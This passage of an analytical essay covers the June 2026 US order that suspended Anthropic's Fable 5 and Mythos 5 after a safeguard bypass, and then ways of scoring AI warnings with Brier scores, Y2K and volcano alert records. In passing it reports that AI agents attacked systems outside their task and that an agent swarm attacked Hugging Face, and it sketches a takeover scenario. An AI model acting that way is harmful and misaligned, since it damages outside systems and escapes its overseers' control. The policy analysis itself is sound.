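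- **9 June.** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.
- **11 June.** Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards.
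- **12 June.** Officials rang Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5.21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.
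- **26 June.** Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June.** He lifted the controls on both models, after 18 days.
- **1 July.** Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again.

### Where the accounts conflict

In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason for the order from the one officials gave reporters. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models. Bloomberg (2026), which saw the letter, noted that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Officials mostly complained to journalists about the gap in the safeguards and Anthropic's attitude to it.

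In the table, the government's side comes from unnamed officials and other sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and from a post by the Trump adviser David Sacks that Fortune (2026) summarised. Anthropic's side comes from its own statements and people close to it.

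| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| **What did the gap expose?** | The full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | A few minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
| **Did Anthropic refuse to act?** | Amodei refused to fix the gap or withdraw the model | It received no details and never refused to fix anything |
| **Was the release careless?** | Yes, although Anthropic knew it would be the first test of the executive order | No, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release |
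| **Were the safeguards good enough?** | The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the first repairs inadequate | CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |

On the first question, Anthropic has published more evidence. It repeated the tests from Amazon's report and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

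The government says it ran its own tests, but it has not published them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The two claims about CAISI may both be true, since it could have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. Outsiders can't determine what Amodei said on the phone.

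### An alarm that nobody can score

The order rested on a capability that had already been demonstrated, so doubts about extrapolating from trends don't apply to it. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The dispute was about whether the public could reach those abilities through Fable 5.

Compared with the five parts of an if-then rule, the order had an indicator and an action but little else.

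| Part of a rule | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| **Indicator** | Amazon's report and unpublished government tests |
| **Threshold** | None published |
| **Margin for error** | None stated |
| **Action** | A licence for every foreign user, effective at once |
| **Condition for lifting** | None stated |

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to set a threshold. After the withdrawal, an official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That can't explain why the government acted when it did, because Fable 5 was already built on a Mythos-level model when Anthropic released it, and a source close to the company says the government knew about the planned release and didn't object. The new information officials received between 9 and 12 June was about the safeguards, for which they had named no standard.

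Lutnick named a harm, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but he is not reported to have said how likely it was, how damaging it would be or when it might happen. Without a stated time frame for the harm, nobody can show that the order was a false alarm.

The order also changed the situation it warned about. Fable 5 was public for three days, became unavailable, and then returned with the gap largely closed. If no spy agency misused the model, the order may have prevented misuse, or there may have been none to prevent. A later attack using Fable 5 would confirm the warning only if the attackers had relied on the same gap.

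### What each view makes of it

Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, yet his company objected to this order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports such a power if a law sets out a fair and open procedure "grounded in technical facts" for using it. The company also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because a standard that any gap can trigger would block every model, including the harmless ones.

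By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the order was about as "extraordinary" as an intervention can be. It restricted people, most of whom had done nothing wrong, because of expected harm, and it came by private letter. Narayanan and Kapoor would not rule out such a measure for that reason alone, but they would want a strong justification, and the government has published very little to justify the order.

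Supporters of if-then rules can criticize this order most easily. They would object that officials were deciding what evidence was enough on the same afternoon they were arguing with the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime, with no formal testing or agreed thresholds.

### The best defence of acting quickly

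Within days of the launch, officials learned of a gap in the safeguards between the public and an exceptionally capable hacking model. They could not have known that afternoon how wide it was. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a "universal" bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Unlike a successful attack on a power grid, switching off a hosted model can be undone. Officials also say they asked first. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, one told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

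Under the cost-loss rule, whether to withdraw a model depends heavily on what else attackers could use. Suppose, using invented figures, that a short withdrawal costs $1 billion and the feared attack would cost $200 billion. If withdrawal would prevent half of that loss, it is worth doing when the probability of an attack is above 1%. If attackers could get nearly the same help elsewhere, so that withdrawal would prevent only 1% of the loss, the probability would have to be above 50%. Anthropic's tests on weaker models are evidence that attackers could get nearly the same help elsewhere.

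This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than a pause of 18 days. Anthropic told officials on the first day that other models could do the same things, and the government could have checked that claim fairly quickly.

### What the 18 days cost and what they bought

Anthropic's customers, who number in the hundreds of millions by its account, lost a product without warning. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages and the long ones that contracts usually cover. The order also made American AI look less dependable abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the order showed the government's programme for exporting AI was no longer relevant to its decisions.

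The order also disrupted security work. The reported gap was in Fable 5, but defenders using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss".

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to major new models, quick reports of serious gaps, and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work already under way.

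Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for such gaps, because governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The scale rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. A company that helps write the scale has a reason to want low scores, so the other firms' involvement matters.

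The 18-day delay achieved little, since the best models' time horizon grows by about 12% in that time at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. Fixing the gap was more useful, but whether it required a shutdown depends on the disputed phone calls. If Anthropic was willing to fix the gap anyway, it could have done so with the models online.

### Doubts about the law

The department often sends private "is informed" letters telling a company that it needs an export licence, for instance to sell chips to a particular Chinese buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers, one covering exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern and the other allowing interim controls on emerging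 technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power.

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to restrict foreigners from every country. It also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

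The government's lawyers could reply that a foreign company can copy a model by training another one on its answers. The essay responds that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from its finished code, yet the rules don't treat giving that code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote about the order in Lawfare, has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not individual answers.

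In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the emerging-technology law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences.

This means that the government's power to act this way is uncertain, and a company that refused to comply might win in court. It doesn't show that the danger was small.

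### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to the public. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

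The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The think tank is a strong critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Officials' statements support the argument. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they skip the voluntary route.

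For the most capable models, "licensing in practice" seems a fair description. The main objection is that OpenAI agreed to a request and the executive order disclaims licensing. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system without a basis in statute, but a company with a model to sell may not want to spend months in court. The arrangement also lacks the protections that a licensing law would normally provide. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them, and Spencer Fane notes that he gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

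### What the government has published since

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also kept the testing metrics secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Selected technology companies got a preview that month. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked in September for the framework to be published.

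Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". At the end of the month, six companies signed a public "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

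Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the testing framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent. By early November the White House's cyber office had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

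Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models on them. But that reason doesn't apply to who makes the decision, how long a review may take, or roughly what level of ability triggers one. Until the government publishes these details, a developer can't know in advance whether officials will hold back its model, and outsiders can't check whether the next order follows a rule.

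## How AI warnings could be issued and scored

Like the June order, most public warnings about AI include no probability or date, so people who act on trends and people who wait for harm can both claim that events proved them right. If both groups issued warnings specific enough to score, a few years of results would give some idea of whose judgement to trust.

### Seven things to state in advance

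The table lists what an issuer must state for a warning to be scoreable. The last column shows how much of this Amodei provided in September 2026, when he warned about a more capable version of the AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

| Part | What the issuer states | Amodei's warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | What has to happen | A swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" |
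| **Size** | The smallest version that counts | No minimum, but "potentially" hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| **Period** | When it has to happen | In 6 to 12 months, so March to September 2027 |
| **Probability** | A number | None (he calls it "my worry") |
| **Deciding source** | Who rules on whether it happened | None |
| **Advised action** | What people should do meanwhile | Slow the improvement of AI capabilities |
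| **Expiry date** | When the advice lapses unless the issuer renews it | None |

The forecast period and the expiry date can differ. A regulator might forecast an attack within twelve months but ask a company to hold back a model for only sixty days, after which the regulator would have to review the evidence. The deciding source matters because people disagree even on whether the Hugging Face attack was a harm or a near miss. With a forecast of "another serious incident", both sides could therefore claim to have been right.

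### Amodei's warning, rewritten

Amodei gave a date and a rough size, which is more than most people who warn about AI have done. But he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of seizing the internet. A seizure would confirm his warning, but if the internet is still working normally in October 2027, that won't show he was wrong, because a swarm may have been able to seize it and never tried.

Amodei also attached the condition that the swarm would be about as misaligned as OpenAI's agents, and so just as willing to attack systems outside its task. A scoreable version would separate these claims and give each a probability. The figures below are invented and are not Amodei's estimates.

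1. **Capability, 40%.** By 30 September 2027, METR or a government testing institute reports that a group of AI agents took over at least half of the 10,000 computers in a sealed test network and kept control for a week without human help.
2. **Misalignment, 25% if the first happens.** By the same date, the same testers report that such agents attacked systems outside their task without anyone telling them to.
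3. **Escape, 20% if the first two happen.** By the same date, agents acting without instructions control at least 10 million outside devices for a week, according to the NCSC or its American counterpart.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 2% chance of the disaster. Someone who thinks Amodei is exaggerating can now say which probability is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept the 40% but dispute the 20%, because they expect defenders to use the same tools.

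The sealed network is a compromise, like the harmless stand-ins that testers use in biology. It has no security staff trying to regain control of the machines, so success there would overstate the danger, but a real attack could exploit weaknesses the test designers had not thought of. Much of the evidence for the first two forecasts would be inside AI companies. Amodei wants companies to admit outside evaluators, who would report incidents and help assess alignment. They could be the deciding source, provided the company didn't control what they published.

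### Two ways to score a forecaster

The simplest check is calibration, which measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster predicted. However, a forecaster who knows that attacks occur in one month out of ten can predict 10% every month and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing dangerous months from safe ones.

The **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling them apart. It is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

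Suppose a forecaster issues ten warnings and one event follows. If the forecaster said 10% each time, the squared errors are nine of 0.1² and one of 0.9², which add up to 0.90 and average to a score of 0.09. A sharper forecaster who said 50% twice, once correctly, and 0% the other eight times would get a better score of 0.05. Both are calibrated, but the second would be much more useful to a regulator.

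The **logarithmic score** is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. The two scores treat extreme confidence very differently:

| Probability stated all ten times | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.10 | Infinite |
| **1%** | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| **10%** | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| **90%** | 0.73 | 2.08 |

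Both are **proper scoring rules**, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, suppose someone believes the probability is b but states p. The expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = b. An expert who exaggerated a risk to get attention, or played it down to avoid looking foolish, would expect a worse score.

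The logarithmic score suits disasters better in one respect, because a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. But the penalty comes only after the disaster, when a poor score matters far less than the harm.

### Why rare disasters need smaller forecasts beside them

The alarmist who says 90% is easy to spot in the table. But the careful forecaster (0.09) and the one who dismisses the risk entirely (0.10) score almost the same, even though the event happened. The gap between those two is even smaller for rarer events.

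If the true probability is p each time, saying p beats saying zero by an average of p² on the Brier score, while luck moves the difference on a single forecast by about 2p√(p(1 − p)). For the careful forecaster's expected lead to reach twice the random variation, the number of independent forecasts has to be

N = 16(1 − p) / p.

That is 144 forecasts for events with a 10% chance and almost 1,600 for events with a 1% chance. At one forecast a month, collecting them would take 12 years for the 10% events and more than 130 years for the 1% events.

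To be useful sooner, a forecasting record has to include predictions of milder events that would come before the disaster. Here are two invented forecasters, one worried and one dismissive, looking ahead to 30 September 2027.

| Event | Worried | Dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| **Five more confirmed cases of agents attacking outside systems unasked** | 80% | 30% |
| **Such agents hold 1,000 outside machines for a day** | 30% | 5% |
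| **They hold a million machines for a week** | 5% | 0.5% |
| **They hold 10 million machines for a week** | 2% | 0.01% |

If only the first event happens, the worried forecaster scores 0.03 and the dismissive one 0.12. If none happens, they score 0.18 and 0.02. Either way, their scores differ clearly within a year, and nearly all of the difference comes from the top two rows. The bottom row changes either average by at most 0.0001.

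One year of this would still be weak evidence, because a single surprise could affect all four events. It also wouldn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to unprecedented ones. But if someone is repeatedly wrong about the top rows, we have reason to discount their forecast for the bottom one. Some AI forecasts already have the right form. Cotra gave a range for the time horizon at the end of 2026 and a probability for that range, and METR's measurements settled the forecast.

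### Warnings that prevent what they predict

There is no formula for distinguishing a false alarm from a warning that prevented harm. The best-known case is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900, and people feared that power, banking and transport systems would fail at once. Organisations around the world spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

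Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted and that, except for a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke. He relies on three comparisons:

- **Countries.** Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and parts of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. They had no more trouble than Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion.
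- **Small businesses.** Many had done nothing, and they reopened in January with few problems.
- **Earlier dates.** People had predicted failures for 1 January and 9 September 1999, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. One consultancy expected 35% of all failures to come that year. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

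*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) defends the Y2K repairs. A Swedish nuclear plant tested its computers by setting them forward to January 2000, and they shut down the reactor. Engineers found and corrected thousands of faults like this one. Some that they missed did damage. A computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

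Thomas also disputes that Italy did nothing. In 1999 Italy spent about $97 on Y2K per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how many computers a country had. Late starters could use tools and corrected software that others had already paid for, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. But the spending figures cover only 1999, and the Americans had probably done most of their spending by then, so the true gap was wider than two to one.

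Both men were defending positions they had taken before January 1, 2000. Thomas had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte, and Quiggin had written newspaper articles calling the fears exaggerated. Quiggin seems right that much of the checking was unnecessary. If the worst forecasts had been sound, Italy should have had visible trouble even if it had made half the American effort per line of code. But Thomas's examples show that doing nothing would have been a mistake.

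The official American verdict is less helpful. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the estimated $100 billion the country spent had been necessary. In September 1999 the committee had named China, Russia and Italy as particular worries, according to *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* in the Los Angeles Times. It now called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that other countries had made more late repairs, and had better back-up plans, than anyone realised. That may be true, but if the committee can explain both trouble and calm, neither outcome is much of a test of its forecast. The committee also noted that companies and governments had no incentive to report failures. Some 32 countries told an international monitoring centre that they had none, although reliable news services had reported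 many.

### A Y2K forecast with numbers

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave a forecast that we can score. In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), he recounts telling a university seminar in July 1998 that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious disruption across Britain, a 15% chance of lesser disruption, a 60% chance of disruption through business failures overseas, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

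On serious national disruption alone, Anderson's Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is close to perfect. His four figures add up to 100%, so we can also score them together by summing the squared errors. If the outcome was "no measurable damage", the total is 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.60² + 0.80², or about 1.03. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 25% would have scored better, at 0.75. Anderson's forecast therefore looks excellent or worse than an uninformed guess depending on which question we score, so an issuer should choose the questions before the outcome is known.

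We can't tell from one forecast whether he was a good forecaster, but he revised it publicly when the evidence changed, which was more useful than getting it right the first time. By early 1999 the university's departments had checked their systems and found no faults that would have seriously affected its work, even if everyone had ignored them. Three weeks before the date, he published a much more reassuring assessment. He noticed that the press had given his earlier warnings "massive coverage" but found the reassurance boring.

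### Scoring a warning that people act on

One remedy is to state two probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a major attack if nobody acts and 3% if companies follow the advice. A regulator can then see how much the advice would reduce the risk. In the cost-loss rule, the share of the loss that acting prevents (e) would be 90%. But only one of the two forecasts can be tested. John Koskinen, who co-ordinated the American Y2K effort, said that without further repairs "the world as we knew it would end". People made the repairs, so nobody can score his forecast. Collecting many such pairs helps only partly. Governments tend to act on the warnings that look most serious, so the cases they leave alone will usually have been milder from the start.

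Comparing places that acted with places that didn't can help show what would have happened without action. Y2K is an example of how easily this comparison can mislead when the inactive places benefit from everyone else's work. The problem would be worse with AI, since a company that makes its model safer does so for users in every country. Organisations may be easier to compare than countries. If half of a country's hospitals followed a security warning within a week and the other half took three months, the difference in successful attacks would help show whether acting quickly had worked, though the faster hospitals are probably more careful in other ways too. A regulator with too few inspectors to help every hospital at once could remove that problem by choosing at random which ones to help first.

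The third remedy is to score only the forecast of the hazard, not of the harm. Engineers did this for Y2K by setting clocks forward to see what failed. When Chrysler tried it at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 80 used dates and only about three of those had a fault. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips (those built into machinery) to fail, but testing late in 1999 pointed to 0.001%. This part of the warning could therefore be scored before January 2000, and it was too high by a factor of at least 2,000.

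This works well for AI when the advised action is a safeguard. Blocking dangerous requests or repairing hospital computers doesn't change what the underlying model can do in a test, so the capability forecast can still turn out right or wrong. It works less well for Amodei's warning, because he advises slowing capability growth itself. If companies slow down and no swarm can pass the test in September 2027, he could say that the advice worked. He could avoid this problem by tying the forecast to a level of ability instead of a date, such as by predicting that agents will pass once the best models have a time horizon of one working month. A slowdown would then delay the test, but the forecast could still be scored.

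Howe shows how to score a capability forecast strictly. Before training the models for each blind test, he fixed the rule and recorded it publicly with a time stamp. To pass the test on a wider model, the ability had to appear within the predicted range in 7 of 10 runs, and it did in all 10. On a new artificial language it did in 9 of 10, as expected for a 90% range. He also stated in advance which results would make him abandon a method. That happened four times, including once with a signal that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice but failed on fresh models. Nobody has scored forecasts this strictly for the largest models, but a developer could start by recording its forecast for each dangerous-capability test before running the test.

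Scoring the hazard forecast is the strongest of the three remedies, because the result comes early and doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened otherwise. But it doesn't measure how much harm the hazard would cause. To assess that, issuers still need the paired probabilities and, where possible, fair comparisons.

### Alert levels and the record of volcanoes

Volcano observatories use graded alert levels, usually numbers or colours, rather than a single warning that is either on or off. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) reports that most schemes combine several of the same elements: the signs of unrest, the state of the volcano, a time scale, and advice on evacuation or keeping away. The level should rise in steps before an eruption and fall if the unrest fades.

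A scheme for AI-assisted cyberattacks might look like this. The details are invented.

| Level | Raise it when | Advice | Lower it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Normal** | – | Test and report as usual | – |
| **2. Elevated** | A restricted model completes a full attack in a test | Install security updates within a week | Defenders have fixed the flaws, or 90 days pass without renewal |
| **3. High** | A model that anyone can obtain does the same | Delay similar releases, and put extra staff on critical systems | Updated systems resist the attack in new tests |
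| **4. Attack under way** | A national agency confirms attacks | Disconnect exposed systems | 30 days pass without a new attack |

The last column supplies what the June order lacked, a stated condition for lifting the restrictions.

Volcanic alert levels have a long and poor record. Winson and colleagues checked 194 eruptions from 1990 to 2013 at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries.

| What happened to the alert level | Share of eruptions |
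|---|---|
| **Never rose** | 39% |
| **Rose only after the eruption began** | 39% |
| **Rose, then fell again before the eruption** | 3% |
| **Rose beforehand, but not to a high enough level** | 14% |
| **Rose beforehand to a suitably high level** | 5% |

Even if the last two rows both count as successes, observatories anticipated only 19% of eruptions. They did better with larger eruptions (about 30%), which usually give stronger signs. More equipment also helped, as observatories anticipated 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby and 43% at those with three or four plus other instruments.

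A third of all the alerts that volcano observatories issued were not followed by an eruption within 30 days. These would be false alarms if they were scored like tornado warnings. Winson and colleagues count them as appropriate because the volcano was restless, and on that basis 55% of alerts were appropriate. Both figures are defensible, but they measure different things, and an AI regulator would have to choose between the same two scoring methods whenever a dangerous capability appeared and nobody used it. It should publish both scores. It should also log the times when it considered raising the alert level and didn't. The observatories kept no such record, so nobody can work out how much unrest they saw without issuing an alert.

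Winson and colleagues suspect that observatories hold back partly because they fear alarming the public or driving away tourists. They recommend raising alert levels more freely, while the science is still uncertain, because late and missing alerts far outnumber premature ones. The evidence on crying wolf supports them, since it suggests that the effect is fairly weak in most cases. A colour scale makes a forecast easier to follow and to check afterwards, but the record gives no reason to think that it makes forecasts more accurate. Better instruments probably do more for accuracy.

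### "Act or explain"

Even a good warning may achieve nothing if its recipients can quietly ignore it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system, can issue non-binding warnings and non-binding recommendations for specific action. Under the law reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Follow-up of the ESRB recommendations*, recipients of a recommendation must report what they did about it and justify anything they left undone. This "act or explain" duty doesn't apply to a warning issued without a recommendation. The board decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, and ESRB's *Recommendations* notes that disclosure can encourage compliance.

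In 2019 the European Systemic Risk Board sent recommendations about risky housing markets to six countries it had already warned in 2016. Its *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) reports the board's third check, which covered 18 requests. The countries had acted on 13. They had done nothing about four, and the board accepted their reasons for two of those. It could not assess the last one, which depended on a change in the law that had not happened. Three countries earned the top grade, and Denmark did worst, with "partially compliant".

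That is a high rate for advice that nobody had to follow, and an article in Financial Forum also describes compliance with the board's warnings and recommendations as very high in practice. It is much less clear whether the recommendations reduced the danger. Vulnerabilities remained elevated in all six countries, and in most of them house prices kept rising until 2022. Prices might have risen further without the recommendations, so, as with Y2K, it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

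The EU could add the same duty to its AI rules fairly easily. If the Commission had to publish its reasons whenever it didn't act on a qualified alert from the scientific panel, outsiders could later compare those reasons with what happened. The duty would also have improved the American order in June, because the government would have explained its action and Anthropic would have answered in writing instead of in a disputed phone call.

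### Who issues warnings and who checks them

An obvious response to Karpf's complaint that Anthropic profits from its own warnings is to make the issuers independent of AI developers. Y2K offers some anecdotal support. Thomas, who worked in the industry, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy replacements. Anderson's university, which had to pay for its own repairs, found far less to worry about. But independent officials have biases too. Quiggin points out that anyone who advised waiting risked blame, and possibly a lawsuit, if a system failed, while nobody got into trouble for spending too much. He suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when considering new saints.

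It matters more that someone other than the issuer decides whether the warning came true. A company could then keep issuing warnings about its own models, which it knows best, and build a track record that others have scored.

Caviola and colleagues found that experts hold back warnings for fear of blame, but we don't yet know whether letting them warn anonymously would produce better warnings or just more of them. Scoring could help here. An intermediary could publish each expert's forecasts and scores under a fixed pseudonym, so that readers could see the expert's track record without learning their identity.

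There is stronger evidence for publishing reviews, mainly because their absence has done so much harm. Australia's only official review of its A$12 billion Y2K effort ran to 17 pages and did not try to compare costs and benefits. The US Senate's Y2K committee published its final report on the day it disbanded, after two years of urging people to spend the money. By contrast, Winson and colleagues could identify which volcanoes needed more instruments because observatories had kept dated records of their alerts. Even so, they had to leave out about a third of the eruptions they looked at, mostly because the records were incomplete.

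An AI regulator could schedule the review when it issues the warning. On the expiry date, someone other than the issuer would publish the forecast, the outcome, what people did in response and what it cost them. The reviewer would also have to examine harmful events that happened without a warning, since issuers have no reason to bring them up. Amodei's warning would be due for review at the end of September 2027.
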